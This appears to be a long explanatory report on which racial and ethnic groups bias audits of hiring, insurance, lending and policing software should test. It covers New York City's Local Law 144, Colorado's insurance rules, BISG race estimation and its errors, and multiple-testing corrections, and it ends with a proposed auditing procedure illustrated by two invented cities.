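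Under Local Law 144, employers in New York City may not use software that largely determines decisions about job applicants or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists the groups auditors must compare. The city took them from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the race and sex of their workers to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The form has one category for Hispanic people of any race and six for everyone else: white, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. A Black Dominican applicant therefore counts as Hispanic and not as Black.

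For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In the rule's example, 412 of 797 white applicants get through the screening, or 51.7%, the highest rate of any group. Among Black applicants, 170 of 390 get through, or 43.6%. Their impact ratio is 0.436 ÷ 0.517, or 0.84. The city sets no pass mark, but federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

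The comparison group is whichever group has the highest rate, so auditors don't have to assume in advance that it is white applicants. In another of the rule's examples, Hispanic applicants have the highest rate and white applicants have a ratio of 0.58. The drawback is that a tiny group can become the comparison group. Auditors must also compare combinations of race and sex. In the same example, four Pacific Islander men tie for the highest rate because three of them scored above the median. If the fourth had too, every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

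An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. The auditor would have to include those four men, who were 2.4% of 168 applicants, but could exclude a group of 19,000 in an audit of a million applicants.

The auditor also leaves out people whose race or sex is unknown, but must report how many there are. The first example had 250 such people. If 100 of them were Black and 30 of those were selected, the Black selection rate would be 40.8% and the ratio would be 0.79 instead of 0.84, assuming the white rate stayed the same. The department's guidance doesn't allow auditors to fill these gaps by inferring people's race.

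The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor with suitable data could add separate ones for Dominican or Arab applicants. Few employers have much reason to pay for that, especially when enforcement is weak. The law has applied since July 2023, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), but state auditors called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among their reasons.

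### Colorado's unfinished test for insurers

Colorado has a broad law on bias in insurance software but does not specify which racial groups to test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) prohibits unfair discrimination based on race, colour, and national or ethnic origin, among other characteristics, including through algorithms. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires life, car and health insurers to have procedures for detecting racial discrimination caused by outside data such as credit scores. It refers to tests that the Division will specify, but does not name any racial categories or a method.

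The Division still hasn't specified them. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that a bulletin reissued on 10 June 2026 excuses insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until the Division adopts rules for them.

A draft regulation for life insurers shows what those rules might look like. The Colorado Division of Insurance released *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* on 27 September 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Under the draft, insurers would estimate each applicant's race with BIFSG, a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) that also uses first names. They would then compare Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white applicants, controlling for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If approval rates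 differed by a statistically significant amount and by at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to look for the data causing the difference.

The four categories only partly suit Colorado. A separate Hispanic group is essential because more than a fifth of the state's residents are Hispanic. But the draft has no category for American Indians, even though the state has two Ute reservations. It also combines Pacific Islanders with Asian people. Combining these groups hid opposite errors in the heart disease equations.

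The draft's test for prices has a less obvious flaw, which is that larger groups pass more easily. Insurers would check whether a group's premiums differed significantly from white customers' premiums, but would measure the size of the gap against the average for all customers, including the group itself. Suppose all customers are Hispanic or white, and Hispanic customers pay $108 for cover that costs white customers $100. If half of the customers are Hispanic, the average is $104, and Hispanic customers pay only 3.8% more than that. That is below the draft's 5% threshold, so the insurer would not have to investigate. If a tenth of the customers are Hispanic, the average is $100.80, the gap is 7.1%, and the insurer must investigate.

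The final stage may be too strict. Insurers would run a regression with and without estimated race, and treat an outside data source as unfairly discriminatory if its coefficient showed "any difference" between the two. Adding a variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients slightly, so almost every outside data source would fail under a literal reading.

### What does the federal retreat change?

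Most bias tests look for what US lawyers call disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. Federal agencies are abandoning this standard. According to NCLC, a consumer law centre, Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has deleted disparate impact from the main federal rules on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Opponents are challenging the change in court, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports the latest case. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department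 followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

In employment, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. New York based its impact ratio on these guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them.

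None of this repeals Local Law 144 or Colorado's statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't amend federal employment law or end private and state-law claims. New York's formula is also written into the city's rule, so it doesn't depend on the federal guidelines.

New York's list of groups is more vulnerable, because the rule defines categories as those employers must report on the EEO-1. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) voted to propose abolishing that report. It argued that sorting workers by race every year, without any allegation of discrimination, conflicts with the principle of colour-blind employment, and estimated that the report costs employers almost $275 million a year. If the proposal becomes final, New York's definition will refer to a requirement that no longer exists. The city could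 easily fix this by writing the seven groups into its own rule.

### How BISG estimates a person's race

Federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, and many insurers and government agencies don't ask either. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed BISG for health plans with the same problem. It combines two imperfect clues, a person's surname and address, in four steps:

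1. Look up the surname in a census table that gives the share of people with that name who belong to each group.
2. For each group, find the share of its national population that lives in the person's census tract.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

In symbols, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

P(race given surname and tract) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(tract given race)

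Suppose that 20% of people with a certain surname are Black, 75% are white and 5% are Hispanic. Two of them live in different tracts:

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname alone | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Tract 1: relative chance of living there | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tract 1: product | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| **Tract 1: estimate** | **65%** | **31%** | **4%** |
| Tract 2: relative chance of living there | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
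| Tract 2: product | 0.04 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| **Tract 2: estimate** | **2.5%** | **94%** | **3%** |

The 4 and the 0.5 mean that a Black American is eight times as likely as a white American to live in tract 1. They aren't the tract's Black and white shares. Using those shares would count the size of each group twice, because the surname figures already reflect that the country has more white people than Black people.

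BISG assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, which is often wrong. A Black person named Pierre is more likely to have Haitian roots, and so to live in Miami, than a Black person named Washington. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, so BISG can mistake them for Hispanic people unless they live in a heavily Asian area.

### Who does BISG get wrong?

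BISG works best for Hispanic and Asian people because many of their surnames are distinctive. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so BISG relies mostly on addresses to tell them apart. The method is much less accurate for American Indians and multiracial people, and it has no category for Arab Americans.

*Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study for a car-finance trade group, tested BISG on mortgage applicants whose race was known. When the test counted applicants as Black only if BISG gave at least an 80% probability that they were, it found only about a quarter of the Black applicants. The trade group had an interest in discrediting BISG, which regulators were using against car lenders, but later academic work also found serious errors. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that large errors for Black owners of small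 businesses made the racial gap in loan approvals look 43% smaller than it was.

The errors also depend on the neighbourhood. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2024), Argyle and Barber compared BISG's estimates with voters' recorded race. Members of minorities were most likely to be misclassified as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. An evaluator who relies on BISG would therefore tend to miss Black borrowers in these areas, and the borrowers it classifies as Black would look poorer than Black borrowers really are.

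BISG's accuracy also depends on how segregated a city is. If a Black person were no more likely than anyone else to live in a given tract, the address would add no information, and anyone with the example surname would be 20% likely to be Black. Even in a tract where the Black multiplier was 2 and the others were 1, the estimate would rise only to 33%. BISG should therefore separate Black and white people much better in metropolitan Detroit than in Honolulu or Colorado, where hardly any tracts are mostly Black. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) objects to BIFSG's "significant error rate", and for Black Coloradans the objection is probably justified.

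### How the errors change a disparity

Wrong guesses about race can make a disparity look smaller or larger, depending on what causes the disparity and how the evaluator uses the probabilities. For example, two tracts might each have 1,000 loan applicants, all either Black or white. BISG gives everyone in the first tract an 80% chance of being Black and everyone in the second a 20% chance, and these figures are right on average.

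Suppose one lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants in both tracts. The true gap is 20 points. The lender approves 64% of all applicants in the first tract and 76% in the second, and those are the only rates the evaluator can see. There are three common ways to use them:

- Weighting counts each person as partly Black and partly white. The Black approval rate appears to be 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 76%, or 66.4%, and the white rate 73.6%, so the gap shrinks to 7.2 points.
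- Classification puts everyone in their most likely group. The first tract becomes "Black" and the second "white", which gives a gap of 12 points.
- Regression estimates how approvals change as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1. The rate falls by 12 points as the probability rises by 0.6, so the estimated gap is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20 points.

A different lender ignores race and approves 60% of applicants in the first tract and 80% in the second. The gap is now 12 points, because more Black applicants live in the first tract. The methods rank differently for this lender:

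| Lender | True gap | Weighting | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats Black applicants worse in both tracts | 20 | 7.2 | 12 | 20 |
| Treats everyone in the first tract worse | 12 | 12 | 20 | 33 |

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in mortgage data, using location alone to estimate race. Classification generally exaggerated disparities, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff, while weighting tended to understate them.

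The choice between classifying people by race and using the probabilities directly could decide whether an insurer passes Colorado's draft test. The draft calls for yes-or-no race variables but doesn't explain how to turn probabilities into them. If the first lender's true gap were 8 points, classification would show 4.8 points, just below the five-point trigger, while a regression on the probabilities would show all 8.

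In both rows of the table, the true value lies between the weighted and regression estimates, or equals one of them. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used the two estimates as the ends of a range, and estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range is valid only if two effects point the same way: Black people must fare worse than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and people with a higher probability must fare worse than others of the same race. The researchers could check this because they had the recorded race of some taxpayers. An evaluator without such a sample has to assume it, but reporting a range is still more honest than reporting a single figure.

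*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) offers a correction that cut the error by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voters. However, the correction assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome once race, location and other known characteristics are taken into account. That is reasonable for a tax deduction, but it is wrong when a landlord turns away anyone called Garcia.

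### When an officer records the race

Police and court records usually list a race, but an official often chose it by looking at the person or copying an old record. Many of these records have no separate field for Hispanic origin. The Urban Institute found in *The Alarming Lack of Data on Latinos in the Criminal Justice System* (2016) that 40 states reported race in their arrest records and only 15 reported ethnicity.

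Officers don't always use a Hispanic category when they have one. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, sheriff's deputies gave 167 tickets to drivers named Lopez over nearly six years and recorded none of them as Hispanic, as ProPublica reported in *If Everybody's White, There Can't Be Any Racial Bias* (2021). The Broward County data behind the COMPAS debate may have a milder form of the problem. About 9% of the defendants are listed as Hispanic, but 25% of the county's residents were Hispanic in 2010. Hispanic residents may have been arrested less often, but staff may also have listed some Hispanic defendants as white.

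This can hide a disparity between Black and white people as well as one involving Hispanic people. Suppose a town has 1,000 drivers in each of three groups, and police stop 200 Black drivers, 150 Hispanic drivers and 50 non-Hispanic white drivers. The Black stop rate is four times the white rate. If officers record every Hispanic driver as white, the records show 200 white stops. An evaluator who divides those stops by the 1,000 non-Hispanic white drivers will find the same rate for Black and white drivers. Dividing by all 2,000 Hispanic and non-Hispanic white drivers would match the stops to the right population, but the Black rate would then be only twice the white rate.

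Comparing Black drivers with everyone else avoids the problem, because the rate for all other drivers is 10% however officers divide them between white and Hispanic. The comparison is less informative, though, because those other drivers include Hispanic drivers, who are also stopped often. Afro-Latino drivers are still a problem, since an officer may record as Black someone who ticked only "Hispanic" on a form.

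If the records include names, an evaluator can use surnames to identify many of the Hispanic people whom the records don't label as Hispanic. This would work well for surnames like Lopez but would miss Hispanic drivers with surnames like Smith. The officer's record of a driver's race is still worth keeping, because an officer who discriminates acts on the race they perceive, which may differ from the one the driver would report. The record becomes misleading mainly when an evaluator calculates stop rates by dividing the number of stops in which officers recorded a race by the number of people who reported that race themselves.

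### Which groups can each source support?

The group that matters most in a city may be one that the available data can't identify:

| Source | Comparisons it can support | Groups it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' answers in EEO-1 categories | Hispanic, and each non-Hispanic race with enough applicants | Arab, Dominican or Black Hispanic people |
| BISG | Hispanic and Asian people; Black people in segregated areas | Arab and Black Hispanic people; American Indian and multiracial people with any reliability |
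| Police or court records without ethnicity | Black people compared with everyone else | Hispanic people; white people who aren't Hispanic |

In San Antonio, BISG should be good enough to compare Hispanic customers with others, but an evaluator should be wary of its results for the city's small and less segregated Black population. In Miami, the usual police categories would put most residents in the white group, so adding surnames is essential, but surnames alone wouldn't reliably separate Cubans from Venezuelans, or Black Hispanic residents from white Hispanic residents.

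An evaluator in Honolulu needs people's own answers about their race or ethnicity, because BISG has a single category for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, which merges the groups the evaluator would most want to compare. In Dearborn, none of the three sources can identify Arab residents. An evaluator there could ask the people affected, or use a list of Arabic names after checking it against people who had reported their own background. Otherwise the evaluator can only compare places, using the census write-in answers if they are available for small enough areas.

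## How should an evaluator choose, and is one standard set defensible?

The available data rule out some groups but usually leave several to choose from. An evaluator in San Antonio could test the Hispanic share, the Black share or both. Some researchers want evaluators to fit the measure of race to each purpose, and others would replace official categories with groups that an algorithm finds. Regulators have good reasons to prefer one list of groups for every city.

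### Fitting the measure to the harm

Hanna and colleagues argue that race is several variables. Drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, they distinguish the race a person ticks on a form from the race that strangers see, the race the person thinks strangers see, and physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person, and which one to use depends on the question. The race people tick on forms is suitable for studying disease rates. A study of racial profiling needs the race that officers see at first glance, and a study of housing discrimination may need the race that landlords infer from an accent or surname.

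Census shares record only how a tract's residents identify themselves, and nobody publishes figures on how strangers would classify them. An evaluator can still choose the census variable that best matches the trait thought to trigger bias. If officers act on appearance, the Black share should include Afro-Latino residents. If landlords react to Spanish surnames, the Hispanic share is a better fit.

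Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to explain their categories, collect several measures where possible, and start from what the affected groups see as unjust. They warn that a standard list isn't enough, because people who adopt it uncritically may come to treat its categories as natural. They also cite a study more favourable to standard lists, in which Howell and Emerson compared five ways of measuring race and found that a five-category measure of self-identified race explained more of the variation in US income, housing and health than the others did. This is decent evidence for a standard set at the national level, but it doesn't show that the same five categories work in Dearborn or Honolulu.

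Collecting several measures also gives an evaluator more results to pick from. An evaluator can carefully explain the chosen measure without disclosing which others they tried and dropped.

### Groups learned from segregation

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe a dilemma. Systems that ignore race will reproduce racial inequality, but systems that use official categories reinforce a classification that began as a ranking of people by status. They propose to infer "race-like" groups from the way a city is segregated:

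1. Record each resident's physical features, social class and national origin as a series of yes-or-no answers.
2. Add up the answers in each census tract and put the totals on a common scale.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of features that varies most between tracts.
4. Score each resident on that combination, and split residents into groups at a chosen cutoff.

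The evaluator then compares these groups as if they were races. Suppose a city's tracts differ mainly because poor residents with Guatemalan roots live in some and richer residents of European descent live in others. Guatemalan origin and low income would get large weights, so the method would put most poor Guatemalan residents in one group. In Dearborn it might find the Arab population, which federal categories don't distinguish. Benthall and Haynes add that the method would avoid imposing national categories where they don't fit and would adapt as a city's population changed.

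One proposed method would replace race with groups based on where people live. The researchers who proposed it had not built or tested it, and they acknowledge that it might produce groups nobody would recognise as races. Hanna and colleagues also object that people still sort each other by race, so a measure that replaces race avoids the problem instead of solving it. They add that groups based on where people live may make little sense in a study of courts or employers, and that readers will interpret them as races anyway.

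The method has other problems as a test for bias. Income helps define the groups, so software that charged poor people more would look racially biased even if it treated equally poor people of every race alike. The evaluator must also choose the features and the cutoff, which leaves at least as much discretion as choosing a census variable. And each city would have its own groups, so nobody could compare results between cities. The method is more promising for finding groups that an official list has missed. The evaluator could then define and test those groups in the ordinary way.

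### How do researchers choose in practice?

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that a leading conference on algorithmic fairness published between 2018 and 2020. Only 24 defined specific racial categories, and they used 14 different sets. The most common set, used in 11 papers, compared Black people with white people. No paper used the exact categories of the census taken every ten years.

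Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice. Some researchers cited the social setting or earlier work, while others used whatever categories their data contained. Researchers facing technical limits tended to use fewer groups. One team tested only the white and Black shares of each community because more variables would have taken too long to compute.

Three of the 24 papers explained what they did with multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other" and one left them out. Four papers reported results for more than one set of categories, but only one explained why.

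Abdu and colleagues accept that different settings can call for different groups. They object to the missing explanations, which would let someone hide discrimination by choosing categories that make a system look fair. Governments can do this too. Abdu's summary of the paper gives the example of Louisiana, which tried to weaken Black voters' power by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

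The study covers the early years of one conference, and one researcher did all the coding, so the exact counts may not apply elsewhere. But academics have less to gain from a flattering result than a company testing its own product, so there is little reason to expect better explanations from vendors.

### The case for one fixed set

A regulator who wants to know whether the same software is fairer in Phoenix than in Fresno needs the same variables in both cities. Laws also need stable terms. New York City's rule on hiring software lists the groups an auditor must test, so employers know them in advance.

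A fixed set makes evaluators use the same formula, but the makeup of the groups can still differ between datasets. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) points out that a "non-white" group could be entirely Hispanic in one dataset and both Black and Hispanic in another. Mickel trained models to predict reoffending on different mixes of people from the COMPAS data. Overall accuracy stayed at about 68%, but the share of Hispanic non-reoffenders whom the models wrongly flagged ranged from 15.8% to 22.8%. The argument is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the published percentages imply that the test included only 57 such people, which makes the difference just four people.

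The best argument for a fixed set of variables is that a vendor who can choose freely can pick one that shows no bias. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. But a vendor usually wants a result that isn't significant.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much a model's fairness score depends on how the evaluator calculates it. They used ACS data to train 61,440 versions of a model that predicts who has public health insurance, then scored each version in 28 ways. Some scores compared white people with everyone else, and others compared each racial group separately. Some left out small groups, and some used only people in Los Angeles or San Francisco. The scores ran from 0, for perfectly fair, to 1. For 94.5% of the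 models, the highest and lowest scores for the same model were at least 0.9 apart.

This overstates the effect of choosing racial categories, because the 28 ways combine that choice with others. When Simson and colleagues compared groups separately, they also used the largest gap between any two groups as the score. The smallest group was about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could change the score a lot. A vendor could still exploit that. The researchers also found that combining all minorities into one group consistently hid disparities between them.

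### How much does a free choice help a vendor?

Suppose that a system treats every group equally, and an evaluator tests four unrelated race variables at the usual 5% significance level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that at least one gives a false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19, or 19%

An evaluator who wanted to embarrass the vendor could report that one result and omit the other three.

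A vendor has more opportunity to exploit the choice of variable. Suppose the system treats all four groups badly, and four independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a regulator fixes one variable in advance, the vendor has a 20% chance of passing. If the vendor can run all four tests and report the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If the system treats only one group badly, the vendor can test an unrelated variable and have a 95% chance of passing.

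Race variables are usually related, however. White alone and non-white are complements, so the four variables in the ResourceRouter study amount to at most three separate tests, which would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The Hispanic and non-white shares also overlap, which lowers the chance further. If all four variables ranked tracts identically, it would be 5%. For four ordinary two-sided tests, the chance is between 5% and 19%.

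An evaluator can estimate the chance of at least one false positive by shuffling the system's scores among the tracts thousands of times, running all four tests after each shuffle, and counting how often at least one is significant. The estimate is rough because shuffling doesn't preserve the similarity between neighbouring tracts.

Overlap also makes false alarms occur together. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* reports an experiment with about 610,000 genetic datasets that contained no real effects. A standard correction flagged nothing in more than 95% of them, but when the variables were correlated, it occasionally flagged as many as 20% of the variables in a dataset. Two overlapping race variables that both show a disparity are therefore not much stronger evidence than one.

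The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four tests and a 5% level, each test needs a p-value of 1.25% or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when variables overlap. But *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* notes that statisticians widely consider it too strict for large numbers of correlated tests.

Correcting too strictly for the number of tests helps a vendor. Meding and Hagendorff tested a model that predicts patients' use of medical care for bias on 134 personal attributes. Three fairness measures showed a statistically significant racial gap before the correction, and only one did afterwards. A vendor could therefore hide a real disparity by adding 130 pointless tests to the audit.

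The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of having any. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest of four with 1.25%, the next with 2.5%, the next with 3.75% and the last with 5%. It flags the largest p-value that passes and every one below it. If the p-values were 0.4%, 2%, 3% and 40%, it would flag three variables and Bonferroni would flag one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that, in large samples, a version of this procedure limits the proportion of false alarms for separate groups, and for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no. The proof doesn't cover tests of overlapping census shares against patrol counts, because those counts aren't yes-or-no outcomes.

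### A common core with local additions

Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring the same core variables in every city and letting evaluators add groups for local reasons, provided evaluators name the added groups before seeing any results. A sensible core would be the Hispanic share, the Black share (alone or in combination with other races), the Asian share and the non-Hispanic white share. Evaluators don't need to test the minority share separately, because it is 100% minus the non-Hispanic white share.

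This core would have revealed the PredPol disparities in Fresno and Portage, the chatbots' preference for white areas in Houston, and the inputs that tracked the Hispanic or Black share in the ResourceRouter cities. It would also catch the opposite effects in the five-tract city. None of these cases needs a variable chosen for one city. But the core would miss unfair treatment of Arab residents in Dearborn, and could easily miss a problem that affected only Dominican residents of Boston. A core is therefore defensible as a minimum but not as a complete test.

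Allowing local additions gives evaluators back some discretion, so the rules should let them add groups but never remove a core one. If a city has too few Black residents for a useful test, the evaluator should publish the estimate with its margin of error and not call the system fair. Evaluators should also correct for multiple tests separately for the core groups and the added ones. Otherwise a vendor could add groups to weaken the core tests.

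Naming the groups in advance works only if the person who names them hasn't seen the results. Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers register their plans before collecting data, but a vendor could run every test privately and then register the favourable ones. A regulator or an outside evaluator should therefore choose the additions. If an unexpected disparity turns up later, the evaluator should still report it, label it as exploratory and test it again on new data.

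The compromise limits a vendor's freedom to choose variables and lets an evaluator adapt to a city's population. It doesn't fully answer Hanna and colleagues' criticism, because the core still relies on official categories. It also can't stay fixed indefinitely, since a combined census question would change what some of the shares measure.

### A procedure for choosing variables

An evaluator could apply the compromise in eight steps:

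1. **State the harm.** "Residents of some neighbourhoods face more police stops" is specific enough to suggest a measure, while "the software is biased" is not.
2. **List the groups.** Start with the core, then add any group with a historical or current reason for concern. Old property deeds, HOLC forms, lawsuits and recent complaints are all useful evidence.
3. **Consult residents.** Do this before the list is final, and ask which groups they think the system harms and what those groups call themselves. Mickel's documentation framework, CIRCSheets, asks which community members the developers consulted and whom the categories might hide. When Mickel applied it to the COMPAS data, many of the answers were "unclear".
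4. **Check each group's numbers and spread.** Work out how large a disparity the test could detect.
5. **Fix the census formula.** Write down the table, the lines, the years, and how the formula counts Hispanic and multiracial people.
6. **Name the comparison group.** Choose the measure of disparity at the same time.
7. **Report every variable tested.** Include those that showed nothing and those with too few people. *False-Positive Psychology* proposes a similar remedy for selective reporting in science, which is to make researchers disclose more about their analyses.
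8. **Recheck when the data change.** New census questions, a new ACS release or a large change in population are all good reasons.

Step 4 matters because a small test can easily miss a real disparity. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate the group sizes needed for tests on individuals. For tests on places, an evaluator needs about 85 tracts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2.

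Minimum group sizes can be misleading, because a group can meet the minimum and still be too small to reveal anything but a very large disparity. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) kept only groups with at least 25 people in the test data. For a group of 25, an error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence.

### Two invented cities

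The Southwestern city has 150 tracts, and its police use software to plan patrols. The Southeastern city has 90 tracts, and an insurer uses software to set home insurance prices there:

| | Southwestern city | Southeastern city |
|---|---|---|
| Largest groups | 54% Hispanic, 30% non-Hispanic white | 46% Black, 37% non-Hispanic white |
| Smaller groups | 6% Black, 6% Asian, 2% American Indian | 12% Hispanic, 3% Asian |
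| Harm to test | More patrols than calls to the police would justify | Higher prices than expected claims would justify |
| Local addition | American Indian residents | Haitian residents |

In the Southwestern city, HOLC's assessors complained about Mexican residents, but the core already includes the Hispanic share. The evaluator adds the American Indian share because several American Indian residents describe frequent stops near a health clinic. Half of the city's American Indian residents live in just four tracts, too few to affect a correlation much, so the evaluator plans to compare patrols in those tracts with patrols in mostly white tracts that have similar numbers of calls.

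In the Southeastern city, old deeds barred Black buyers, and the core set already covers Black residents. Haitian homeowners have complained about their premiums, so the evaluator adds a Haitian variable from the ACS ancestry question. Nearly all Haitian residents also count in the Black share. Comparing Haitian areas with white areas might only repeat the result for Black residents, so the evaluator compares Haitian areas with other mostly Black areas that have similar expected claims.

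After registering these plans, the evaluator calculates the Spearman correlations for the core. The outcome is patrols or prices, after adjusting for calls or expected claims:

| Variable | Southwestern city | Southeastern city |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Black share | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Asian share | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Non-Hispanic white share | −0.34 | −0.43 |

Even with the Bonferroni correction, a correlation above about 0.20 would be significant in the Southwestern city, as would one above about 0.26 in the Southeastern city. Hispanic areas get extra patrols in the Southwestern city, and Black areas pay extra in the Southeastern city. The white shares mostly show the same disparities in reverse, so they aren't separate findings.

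If each company had been free to choose one variable, the patrol company could have reported the Black share and the insurer could have reported the Hispanic share, and both would have passed. A national rule requiring only the Black share would have detected bias at the insurer but not at the patrol company.

The evaluator also finds that the four tracts with many American Indian residents get 1.5 times as many patrols as the comparison tracts. Four tracts are too few to tell whether the difference is due to chance, so the evaluator publishes the figure with its margin of error and asks the police for records of individual stops. In the Southeastern city, people in Haitian areas pay about the same as people in other mostly Black areas. The complaints were justified, but the higher prices affect Black neighbourhoods generally.
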